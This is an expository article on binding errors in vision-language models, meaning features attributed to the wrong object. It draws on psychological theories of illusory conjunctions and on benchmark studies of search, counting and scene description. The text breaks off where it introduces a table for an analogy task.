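# Binding errors in vision-language models as a cause of confident false statements

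## What a binding error is and how a model comes to state one

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about documents. When a picture contains several objects, the model has to recognise the objects and their features (colour, shape, location and the like) and keep track of which features belong to which object. Researchers call the second task binding. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) illustrate it with one image of a red square and a blue circle and another of a blue square and a red circle. Both images contain the same colours and shapes, and only the pairing differs.

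A binding error, or misbinding, is a report that assigns one object a feature that belongs to another object in the input. People also make these errors, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions, when they see a crowded scene only briefly. A binding error in a model's answer can be hard to spot because each part of the sentence is true of something in the picture.

### Four wrong answers about one picture

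Suppose a photograph shows a red cup, a blue bowl and a green plate in a row on a table, from left to right. A model could get it wrong in at least these ways:

| Answer | What is wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "The bowl is red." | The cup is red. | Binding error |
| "The bowl is yellow." | Nothing in the picture is yellow. | Unsupported answer |
| "The bowl is purple." | The bowl is a dark blue, not far from purple. | Recognition failure |
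| "There are two cups", or "The bowl is on the far left." | There is one cup, and the bowl is in the middle. | Wrong count or place |

A wrong location can be a binding error, because location is also a feature. "The bowl is on the far left" gives the bowl the cup's location. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) classify this kind of swap as misbinding in *InstaBind-Lite*, a test with photographs of several similar objects. "The bowl is on the floor" would be an unsupported answer, since nothing in the picture is on the floor. A count belongs to the whole scene rather than to any single object, so a wrong count is by definition not a binding error, although Assouel and colleagues suspect that counting also depends on binding.

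Common classifications of model errors do not make these distinctions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts a blue dress described as red under "attribute hallucination", together with wrong numbers, sizes and places, whether or not something else in the picture is red. *HalLoc* (2025) has a similar class for any incorrect property of a single object. Under either scheme, the red, yellow and purple bowls are the same error. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) points out that an answer with a wrong attribute can pass tests that only check whether the objects it mentions exist, because the object is in the picture.

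Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong answer to a question about the colour of one object in a group of the same kind, such as one of several cups. If the answer is the colour of another object in the group, they call it a misbinding. If it matches no object in the group, they call it out-of-set. The misbinding rate is the share of all questions that result in a misbinding.

The rule is sensible, but it classifies answers by their content, not by how the model arrived at them. Suppose a model cannot identify the bowl's colour and guesses at random among the eleven basic colour words of English. Ten of the possible guesses are wrong, and two of those, red and green, are the colours of neighbouring objects, so one wrong guess in five would look like a binding error. If a model calls a greenish-blue bowl "green", it may have misread the shade or taken the colour from the plate. Xu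 and colleagues reduce this second problem by choosing objects with clearly different colours and removing uncertain cases. The rule can also miss binding errors. If a model gives a cup the colour of the tablecloth, the answer counts as out-of-set because the tablecloth is not a cup.

### From pixels to a sentence

Most vision-language models with a published design have a vision encoder, a connector and a language backbone. The model first cuts the picture into small square patches, 16 pixels on a side for the encoders in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, or long lists of numbers. It combines information from different patches as it does this, so the vector for a patch of the bowl's rim can also include information about its surroundings.

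The connector then converts these vectors into the format that the backbone uses for words, and often shortens the sequence as well. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that Qwen (2025) describes in a technical report, the connector merges each 2×2 block of neighbouring vectors into one. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses three open models that each turn a picture of 448×448 pixels into 256 image tokens, or one token per 28×28 pixels. A bowl 150 pixels across would spread over two or three dozen of them. No single token represents the bowl, so the model has to assemble it from tokens that lie next to those of the cup and the plate.

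Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole pipeline as one formula:

VLM(*x*, *σ*) = LM(FLAT(CONN(*ψ*(*x*)), *φ*(*σ*)))

Here *x* is the picture and *σ* is the question. The vision encoder is *ψ*, the connector is CONN, and *φ* turns the question into text vectors. FLAT joins the image tokens and text vectors into one sequence. LM is the language backbone, which outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

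The backbone writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has already written, as *CWCD* (2026) describes for a model that writes X-ray reports. Suppose the text so far is "The bowl is", and the backbone gives "red" a probability of 0.55 and "blue" 0.40, with the remainder spread over other words. If the model takes the most likely token, it writes "red", and any later words about the bowl build on that. The finished sentence doesn't show that "blue" had a probability of 0.40.

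Not every model fits this description. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and feeds patches of 48×48 pixels almost directly into the backbone, through a single matrix multiplication. The encoder's work still seems to happen, but later, inside the backbone. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a given fact from a model's internal vectors) to identify which of 31 concepts an image showed. In Gemma 4 12B, the probes were right 8.4% of the time at the backbone's input and 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, they were already right 94.2% of the time at the input. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that the architecture of Google's Gemini, a closed commercial model, is undisclosed, so the typical design can only be called typical of open models.

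### Where the link can go missing

The model has to preserve the pairing of "blue" with "bowl" through every one of these stages. It can first lose the pairing in the encoder, though whether the pairing can be recovered there depends heavily on how the encoder's output is read. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 distractors. They scored the classifiers on pairs of pictures that differed only in a swap of the target's features. Classifiers that saw one vector for the whole image reached at most 3.5%, about chance. A classifier that could weight individual patches reached 93.5% with the same frozen encoder. The information was in the patches, but pooling them into one vector obscured it. This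 is a problem for systems that compare a picture with a caption through a single summary vector. A typical vision-language model avoids that particular loss because it passes many image tokens to its backbone.

The connector could also lose information. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar vectors) before and after the connector, and found that about half of them changed in two of three models. This may not mean that information was lost. The third model, Qwen2.5-VL, kept only about a tenth of its neighbours, yet its vectors were much better after the connector than before it for finding pictures of the same bird species. The comparison also concerns whole images, so it is only indirect evidence about binding. Li and colleagues made a more local measurement by trying to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the connector's output.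 Poorly reconstructed patches tended to coincide with wrong answers about those parts of the picture.

Assouel and colleagues found that the backbone of the model they studied first works out the position of the object in question and then retrieves the features from that position. An error in the first step would make it retrieve a correctly read colour from the wrong place. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, trace the position information mostly to the vision encoder, with the backbone in a secondary role. An error that appears in the backbone may therefore have started in the encoder.

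A model can locate the right evidence and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers put more attention on the relevant region of a picture than on the rest, whether the answer is right or wrong. But attention to the bowl does not show that the model extracted the bowl's colour, so this result does less to identify the source of the error than it might appear to.

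### Three senses of "confident"

"The bowl is red" sounds confident. The word can mean three different things here, and they need different measurements.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) defines assertive wording by how definitive the output appears, whatever the model's internal confidence. To measure it, researchers have a language model rate the text. The rating instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) use a scale from 0 to 1 on which "This is certainly the case" ranks above "This might be the case".

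Another sign of confidence is a high probability on the answer words, which researchers can read directly from an open model. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probability over every token of the answer. In a full sentence, that average can hide a low probability on one word. If "The", "bowl" and "is" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 and "red" has 0.40, the mean is 0.84. The probability of the colour word is more informative about a binding error here.

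The last is a stated confidence figure, such as the "90%" a model outputs when a user asks how sure it is. The model generates this figure as more text, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the probabilities.

Fluent wording is not evidence of high stated confidence or high answer probability. In the example above, the model writes the same four words whether "red" had a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Hedging words are not a dependable guide either. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same hedge went with very different internal confidence from one dataset to another. The two numerical measures are not interchangeable either. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 text-only models.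 The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

Models that take images show a similar gap. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found persistent mismatches between stated confidence and accuracy, with some improvement in models that reason with images. Ferdous tested two small models on 100 photographs of food, both clean and degraded. The average stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, though it gave only one wrong answer on the clean photographs. When Ferdous darkened the photographs severely, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, but stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and mean token probability by only 0.06. A high token probability can therefore accompany an answer that is little better than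 a guess. Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating probability as the true measure of uncertainty.

### The claim in three parts

Blaming a confident false statement on a binding error means claiming that the model detected the features, attached them to the wrong object, and answered without any sign of doubt. Any one of these claims could be false while the other two are true.

Perception has to be checked separately from the original question. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) use a test that can be adapted for this, although they apply it to factual questions about landmarks, people and species. They ask the model whether the picture shows the correct entity and whether it shows each of three decoys. The model passes only if it says yes to the correct entity and no to every decoy, which random yes-or-no guessing would achieve one time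 in sixteen. For the table scene, the questions would be whether the picture contains a bowl and whether anything in it is blue, with yellow things and spoons as decoys. A model that passes and still describes the bowl as red probably did not fail at recognition. Vo and colleagues caution that labels assigned this way are operational and do not establish a cause.

If a reported feature matches another object in the picture, that is some evidence that the model attached it to the wrong object. But the match could also be a lucky guess or come from the language prior, an expectation learned from training data, such as that lemons are yellow. If a picture shows a green lemon beside a yellow cup and the model reports a yellow lemon, the colour could have come from the cup or the prior. Changing the cup's colour to orange gives stronger evidence. If the model then reports an orange lemon, the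 colour came from the cup, and if it still reports a yellow one, the prior is the better explanation.

Evidence that a model lacks doubt has to match the sense of "confident" in use. A study that records only a model's ordinary answers can establish only that their wording is assertive. Researchers must ask the model separately for a stated confidence figure, and they need access to its output distribution to measure answer probabilities. Ferdous notes that earlier researchers who tested commercial models under image corruption did not have this access.

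## Why shared features can end up on the wrong object

Much of the theory about binding errors in vision-language models comes from far older psychological research on binding errors in people. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that human vision works in two stages. The visual system first registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, analysing each kind separately. Attention then moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each location into an object. Without attention, features can combine more or less at random, although expectations make some combinations unlikely, such as a blue sun in a yellow sky.

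### Illusory conjunctions in people

Much of the early evidence came from search times. Treisman and Gelade asked six people to look for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so only the combination of colour and shape was unique to the target. When the green T was present, each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search, compared with 3.1 milliseconds when the same people looked for a blue letter or an S among the same distractors. With a single letter on the card, the two tasks took about equally long. The combination was therefore hard to find only when other objects had its colour or shape.

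Slow searches are only indirect evidence of misbinding. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) looked for the errors directly in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. They briefly showed people three coloured letters with a digit on either side. Participants reported the digits first, then any coloured letters they had seen. Putting the digits first was meant to stop them from attending to each letter in turn. According to Treisman's later account in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, participants combined a colour and a letter wrongly on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination.

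That rate is weak evidence of how often people misbind in everyday life. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) points out that the researchers adjusted the display time to set the difficulty. People would make no errors if they had more time and would just guess if they had less.

In Treisman and Schmidt's experiment, participants seemed to be about as sure of illusory conjunctions, in which they combined features wrongly, as of their correct answers. Hann's (1994) *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features* reports that they described 0.04 items per trial as doubtful when they were correct, 0.05 when they had combined features wrongly, and 0.16 when they had reported a feature that was not in the display. In Hann's own experiments, participants were less confident in illusory conjunctions than in real sightings, but more confident than in other false reports. They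 looked for a plus sign among horizontal and vertical lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across several versions, average ratings ranged from 4.50 to 4.81 for real plus signs, from 3.03 to 3.95 for illusory ones, and from 2.62 to 3.35 for false reports from displays with only one kind of line, which could not produce a plus by recombination.

Some apparent illusory conjunctions are only guesses, and researchers correct for this by counting reports of absent features. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, used four possible colours, two of which appeared in each display. Someone who guesses blindly will name the target's colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour equally often and an absent colour half the time. Guessing should produce half as many swapped colours as absent ones, and only swaps beyond that number count as illusory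 conjunctions. The correction can be large. In one of Hann's experiments, participants reported a false plus sign in 29.5% of displays that had both kinds of line and in 15.7% of displays that had only one. If the second figure is the rate of guessing, slightly less than half of the false reports for displays with both kinds of line were illusory conjunctions.

A harder objection is that attention may not explain why the effect disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt's participants did not have to report digits. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, argued that the conditions with and without digit reports also differed in display time, in how soon participants answered and in how certain they were about the target's location. Perhaps people saw the letters correctly and mixed them up in memory while they reported the digits. Henderson and McClelland tested this by telling participants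 only after the display which item to report first. The effect was weaker when participants reported the letter first, but it did not disappear, so memory cannot be the whole explanation.

Their results did not fully support the original theory either. Errors depended mostly on where the target was relative to the nearest digit, and hardly at all on whether the other letter was in the region participants were supposed to attend to. They argue that most illusory conjunctions in the literature involve objects close together, and may result from crowding, the difficulty of seeing an object with others right beside it. Such errors occur even with long display times and no second task.

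Another explanation, modeled in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception* (Ashby et al., 1996), is that people identify the features correctly but are unsure where each one is. Hann's work gives this some support. If two lines had detached from their locations and merged into a plus sign, people should have counted one fewer item, but their counts did not fall. The features seem to have kept at least some connection to their original places.

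### What a sum of features leaves out

The same problem arises in any system that represents several objects with a common set of features. Take the earlier example of two pictures, one with a red square and a blue circle and the other with a blue square and a red circle. Suppose a network has one unit for each colour and each shape, and represents a scene by adding up the features of its objects:

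| Code | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle | Units for 8 colours and 8 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: red, blue, square, circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 |
| Combined: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 64 |

The shared code is the same for both pictures, so no later stage, however powerful, can recover the pairing from it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a feature code, which lists the features in a scene, and an object code, which lists the objects. The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. If the two pictures above are equally likely, someone who knows only the features needs one more bit of information to tell which picture it is.

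Adding location to the list helps only if the code ties it to the other features, for example by recording "red at the left" as a single item. If location is added as a separate item, the list "red, blue, square, circle, left, right" still describes both pictures.

The combined code solves the problem, but it needs 64 units instead of 16 in this example, and would need 512 instead of 24 if the objects also came in eight sizes. Its representations of a red square and a red circle also have no units in common, so what a network learns about one doesn't carry over to the other.

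A product code is a compromise. Huang and colleagues mention one version, the tensor product that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described in 1990, as a possible way to encode objects. Each colour and each shape has its own vector, and the code for an object multiplies every number in its colour vector by every number in its shape vector. The result is a grid of numbers, and the code for a scene is the sum of the grids of its objects:

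*M* = **red** ⊗ **square** + **blue** ⊗ **circle**

The other picture gives **blue** ⊗ **square** + **red** ⊗ **circle**, which is a different grid. To find the colour of the square, the network multiplies the grid by the vector for "square". If all vectors have length 1, the result is

*M* · **square** = **red** + (**circle** · **square**) **blue**

The term in brackets measures how similar the two shape vectors are. If the vectors have nothing in common, the term is zero and the answer is pure red. If the term is 0.3, the answer is red with some blue mixed in. A product code can therefore also cause binding errors, especially between objects with similar descriptions.

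The size of this code depends on the length of the vectors. With eight numbers for each colour and eight for each shape, the grid has 64 entries, as many as the combined code. With four numbers each, it has only 16, but eight vectors of four numbers cannot all be unrelated to one another, so reading out some features will partly pick up others. The main advantage over the combined code is that the same multiplication works for any pair, so a network that has vectors for "purple" and "triangle" can represent a purple triangle without having seen one.

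### Why a network would share features anyway

Binding matters so much to theorists of neural networks because it affects how networks handle combinations that nobody has seen before. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that networks generalise less well than people because they cannot flexibly bind information that is spread across the network. They divide the task into three steps: separating the input into objects, keeping those objects apart in the network's internal representation, and combining them to draw new inferences. If a network swaps the colours of a cup and a bowl, it may have failed to separate the two objects at the first step, or it may have separated them and then mixed up their features at the second.

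Frankland, Webb and Cohen (2021) explain why a capable system would have this problem, and Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) summarise their argument in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. Reusable features let a system apply what it has learned about red triangles to other red objects. But when the system processes several objects at once, the objects interfere with one another because they share the same features. The system can avoid this interference by processing one object at a time, which is slower, or by giving up reusable features, which makes it worse at generalising.

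Let *s* be the similarity between the codes of two objects that share one of their two features, on a scale from 0 for objects with nothing in common to 1 for identical objects. In the shared code *s* is 0.5, and in the combined code it is 0. Suppose a network detects red squares by adding up how similar each object in the scene is to a red square. A scene with a red square and a blue circle scores 1 + 0 = 1. A scene with a red circle and a blue square has no red square. It scores *s* + *s* = 2*s*, which is 0 in the combined code but 1 in the shared code, the same as the scene with a red square.

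With the shared code, both scenes score 1, so the network cannot tell them apart. If *s* is 0.25, the second scene scores only 0.5, but the network also applies less of what it has learned about red squares to red triangles. Four objects that each share one feature with a red square would still bring the score back to 1. Nurisso and colleagues (2025) mathematically derived this kind of trade-off between generalising across similar inputs and identifying which inputs are present.

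Campbell and colleagues conclude from this theory that models that make binding errors must have learned reusable features, because separate codes for each combination of colour and shape would not interfere. The errors would then be a side effect of something useful. This inference seems too strong, because a model with a separate code for every combination could still attend to the wrong part of the image and report the wrong object's colour.

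*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that at least one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has reusable features. The paper used pictures of single coloured shapes and measured how similar the model's internal vectors were for each pair of colour-shape combinations. The pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the one that a shared code would produce, and 0.63 with the one for a combined code. Some of the second correlation is expected even if the code is shared, because under either code an object is most similar to itself. Each picture contained only one object, so the comparison shows that the model reuses features but doesn't test whether they interfere when several objects are present.

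### How far the theory fits a transformer

Vision-language models use transformers, a kind of network that keeps a separate vector for each token, so a token from the middle of the bowl can carry the bowl's colour without any of the cup's. The sum code, which adds everything in a picture into one vector, therefore mostly doesn't describe how these models work. Huang and colleagues found that the full set of tokens in the vision encoders they tested preserves binding almost perfectly, while the summary token has less than half of the binding information.

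This moves the problem from storing the pairing to reading it. A transformer gathers information from its tokens through attention, which computes a weighted average. Each token gets a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and its weight is

weight = *e*^score / (sum of *e*^score over all tokens)

Suppose a picture contains a blue cup with a handle and a red cup without one, and the question is what colour the cup with the handle is. Suppose also that each cup is a single token, and that the blue cup's score is higher by 1 because it matches both "cup" and "handle", while the red cup matches only "cup". The blue cup then gets 73% of the weight and the red cup 27%. If there are three red cups without handles, the blue cup gets 48% and the red cups together get 52%, so the average is more red than blue even though every token has the right colour.

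Even if the model has stored the scene perfectly, a sum code can therefore reappear when the model reads it, but this does not have to happen. If the blue cup's score exceeded each red cup's by 4 instead of 1, the three red cups together would get only about 5% of the weight. Real models also have many layers, each with several attention operations in parallel, and later layers can correct a blurred reading by earlier ones. Whether objects interfere depends on how sharply the model selects among them, which cannot be determined from the theory alone.

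Haputhanthri and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searches for a target, its attention goes mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target. They take this as confirmation that interference causes the errors, but a good search would produce the same pattern. Someone looking for a green T would check the green letters and the other Ts, but would have no reason to check a red L. The finding is consistent with interference, but showing that the attention weights cause the wrong answers would require intervening on those weights.

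The word "attention" can also be misleading. In feature integration theory, attention prevents errors by going to one object at a time. A single attention operation in a transformer covers all tokens at once, so it is closer to the parallel stage, where errors originate according to the theory. People in these experiments also saw a display only for a moment, whereas a model has access to the whole picture for as long as it is writing. However, the model's computation for each token of the answer is limited because the number of layers is fixed. Campbell and colleagues compare models to people who have to answer quickly, which is reasonable as long as the comparison refers to this limit and not to a lack of time to look.

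Ashby's explanation, that features are misplaced because their location is uncertain, may carry over to vision-language models more easily than the idea of free-floating features. It fits the two-step process that Assouel and colleagues found in one model, where a slightly wrong position would lead the model to a real feature of the wrong object.

### What the theory predicts

If binding errors explain a good share of wrong answers, the wrong features should come from other objects in the scene more often than blind guessing would produce. Informed guessing is harder to rule out because it can produce the same pattern. A model that fails to identify a bowl's colour, but detects red and green in the scene, may guess between those two. A wrong guess would look the same as a swap, and correcting for blind guessing would not remove it.

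Errors should also rise with the number of shared features, even if the number of objects stays the same. Campbell and colleagues measure this sharing by counting feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these pairings of colour and shape could report a yellow X that isn't there. But more sharing does not always produce more visible errors. If every object is a green triangle, swapping their colours and shapes never makes the description wrong, though the model might still miscount them.

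The two versions of the theory differ on which objects' features get swapped. If features float freely, distance should matter little, and an object might get its colour from a second object and its size from a third. If the model reads features from the wrong location, most swaps should be between neighbours, and when an object's colour and size are both wrong, they should tend to come from the same neighbour.

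Finally, showing the model each object in a separate image should reduce binding errors, because the image contains no other objects whose features could be assigned to the wrong one. An improvement would be weak evidence by itself, since a cropped picture is also less cluttered and often shows the object at a higher resolution. A stricter test would keep every object in place at its original size and change only the neighbours' features, so that they share none with the target. If interference between shared features is the cause, errors should fall even though the picture is just as crowded.

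## Tests with drawn scenes of coloured shapes

Drawn scenes are useful for testing these predictions because the experimenter controls which objects share which features. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues used them to test OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all leading models at the time. The models had to search for a target, count objects, describe scenes and solve visual analogies. Campbell and colleagues attribute the failures on all four tasks to binding, but the case is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

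### Searching for a combination

Each search picture contained between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also contained a target. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, so the model only had to detect something green. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to find it. Campbell and colleagues made 1,000 pictures of each kind, and as many again with three-dimensional spheres and cubes. All four models were always right in the easy version. In the hard version, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects increased.

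Treisman and Gelade found a similar contrast in how long people take to search, and Campbell and colleagues liken the models to people who have to answer at a glance. This comparison is doubtful because the prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering, so a model could list every letter before deciding. A wrong answer could then result from leaving a letter off the list as easily as from giving a letter the wrong colour. Campbell and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their scores don't distinguish between these two errors.

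The target in the flat drawings was always green, so the easy version needed a control. Campbell and colleagues varied the colours from picture to picture and asked whether all the shapes had the same colour. They report the same result, but show it only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) also used random colours, and asked which quarter of the picture contained the odd digit out. When that digit had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, with no decline up to 99 distractors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 68% of the time and got slightly worse as the number of distractors grew.

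A decline in accuracy as objects are added is not by itself evidence of binding errors. Burden and colleagues also drew all the digits in one colour and asked for the 2 among 5s, or the 5 among 2s. The correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy and the number of distractors was −0.27, about the same as when colour and shape both mattered (−0.24), although there were no colours to mix up. They interpret this as a failure to combine line segments into a digit. But the two digits were mirror images at random angles, so GPT-4o may have had trouble telling them apart.

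Overall accuracy does not distinguish false reports from missed targets. The clearest sign of an illusory conjunction is a false report, such as reporting a green L in a picture that has only red Ls and green Ts. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) points out that simpler models often default to "false" (no target), so they score well on pictures without a target. A model that always answered "false" would score 50% on Campbell's test without making any false reports.

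In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) measured missed targets and false reports separately. They showed the same pictures to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The pictures had 4 to 256 items, and the target was a solid yellow square (a cube in the 3D pictures). When the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, the models rarely missed the target. But with 256 items, they reported it in more than half of the pictures without it.

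Their other conditions work as controls, much like Hann's displays with only one kind of line. The models made errors in under 5% of cases when the distractors were blue squares and blue circles, so that only the target was yellow. They were also highly accurate when the distractors were yellow circles and blue circles, so that only the target was square. They tended to report false yellow squares when some objects were yellow and others were square, which is good evidence of a binding failure. It does not show that the models combined the features incorrectly, since a model that checked for yellow and for squares separately would give the same answers.

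In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) found the opposite pattern in other models. The models had to say whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 54%, both about chance. Nearly all the errors were missed targets, so these models must have answered "no" to almost every picture. They may have mistaken the red T for a black one, which would be a binding error, or they may have overlooked it.

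Newer models have nearly solved this version of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 90% of the time with 32 letters, and 98% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reached 98%, which is one error in 50 pictures. GPT-5.5 generated about five extra reasoning tokens for each additional letter when the target was present, and almost none when searching for a unique colour. Opus 4.8 did equally well with a median of about five tokens per picture. Campbell and colleagues thought the most obvious way for models to overcome binding problems was to process objects one at a time. If Opus 4.8 does this, it does not need to write the steps out.

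### Counting objects that look alike

In Campbell's counting task, each picture contained 1 to 20 objects, which were identical, differed only in colour, differed only in shape, or differed in both. The models were very accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate from six onwards. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all objects were identical.

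Campbell and colleagues take this as further evidence of binding problems, because varied objects overlap less in a shared code. But swapping colours or shapes between identical objects changes nothing. The model has to tell them apart by their positions, and failing to do that is a different problem from calling a blue bowl red. The two problems could be related, since a model that confuses two positions might also read a colour from the wrong one, but the counts alone are not enough to establish this.

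The prompt could also explain the result, because it asked the models to describe each object before giving the total. It is easier to see which objects a model has already covered in a list such as "red star, blue heart, yellow cloud" than in "green circle, green circle, green circle". Variety may have helped the models keep track of their own list, and only experiments on a model's internal state can show whether it also reduced interference.

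Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, give some support to the explanation based on lists. Mixed shapes made counting harder when they asked nine models for a number without a written count. Their models and pictures also differed from Campbell's, so the comparison is rough.

The limit of about five objects no longer holds for the best models. Jia and colleagues estimated the largest number of black dots that each model could count exactly at least 80% of the time:

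| Model | Largest number counted reliably |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 |

Some of these estimates are rough, such as the one for Grok 4.20, which has a range of 3 to 20. Objects in photographs were much harder to count than dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly on all 50 pictures in a shared set with up to 60 dots each, but on only 52% of photographs with 8 to 80 objects.

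To find out how the counts go wrong, Jia and colleagues had models place a numbered tag on each object and compared the tags with the true positions. In the photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped 38.1 of every 100 objects and placed 4.4 duplicate tags. When the model tagged the same dots in opposite orders, its two counts agreed in 44% of pictures, compared with 65% when it repeated the same order. These errors resemble losing one's place and are consistent with the idea that the difficulty is in tracking locations.

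A model can also give a wrong count that has nothing to do with the image. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked four models to count overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers for images with more than five circles, 99.74% were "five". The model seems to have relied on the familiar logo instead of the picture, much as a language prior can lead a model to call a green lemon yellow.

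Some counting questions require calculation after the model has read the picture. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked models questions such as how many routes connect two corners of a grid, and had them transcribe the drawing before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 144 errors, and in 115 of those cases it had transcribed the drawing perfectly. Counting routes is much harder than counting dots, so this proportion may not apply to ordinary counting. The result does show that a wrong number is weak evidence that a model misperceived the picture, unless researchers also check what the model read.

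### Feature triplets

Campbell and colleagues designed their scene description task to vary interference more directly. Models listed the colour and shape of each object in flat scenes of 10 to 15 objects and three-dimensional scenes of 8 to 12. The score was the number of edits needed to correct the model's list. The models made more errors in scenes with more feature triplets, and also in scenes with more objects. Image generators also made more errors when the scene they were asked to draw contained more triplets.

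In the earlier example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can lead a model to falsely report a yellow X. The green triangle links the other two objects because it shares its colour with the X and its shape with the yellow triangle. The number of such triplets can grow quickly, because an object that shares only its colour with *a* other objects and only its shape with *b* others is the link in *a* × *b* triplets. If a green circle and a red triangle are added to the example, the green triangle shares its colour with two objects and its shape with two others, so the five objects contain four triplets.

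It is less obvious why triplets should cause more errors. Suppose a model has the correct lists of colours and shapes but no information about how they pair up, so it assigns the colours at random. In the example, the colours are green, green and yellow, and the shapes are X, triangle and triangle. The description is wrong only if the X is assigned yellow, which happens one time in three. If the objects were a green X, a yellow triangle and a red circle, only one of the six possible pairings would be correct, so the model would be wrong five times in six.

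If the model lost all information about which features belong together, it would make fewer errors when objects share features. Campbell and colleagues found more errors, so if binding caused them, sharing features must make the model more likely to confuse two objects. This would fit a model that usually pairs features correctly but sometimes takes a feature from a similar object.

One result from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues fits this measure quite well. The models searched for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. They did worse when the researchers replaced some of these shapes with blue circles, which share neither colour nor shape with the target. People did not find the new mixture harder. Fewer distractors now resembled the target, but the picture contained triplets of a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square, in which moving the yellow to the blue square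 produces the target. The models also tended to answer "present" in this condition.

The scoring of the description task is a more serious weakness, because any mistake in the list requires an edit, whether the model swapped two colours, left out an object or misread a shade. The 15 possible colours included red, magenta and salmon, which a model could easily confuse without any binding error. Campbell and colleagues also varied the number of triplets by changing how many different colours and shapes a scene contained. The models miscounted in scenes with little variety, so some of the extra errors may be objects that they left out. To measure binding errors, researchers would have to count how often a wrong item combines features of two real objects, and compare this with the rate expected by chance.

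### One picture or several

The analogy task tested whether models do better when they see fewer objects at a time. Each of the 200 problems had three pairs of coloured shapes. The two objects in a pair could have the same shape or different shapes, and the same colour or different colours. The model had to decide which of two pairs matched the first pair in both respects. Campbell and colleagues showed the three pairs either together in one image or in three separate images. They also asked the models to list all the features, to name one feature of one object, and to say whether two objects matched. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one image and then with three.

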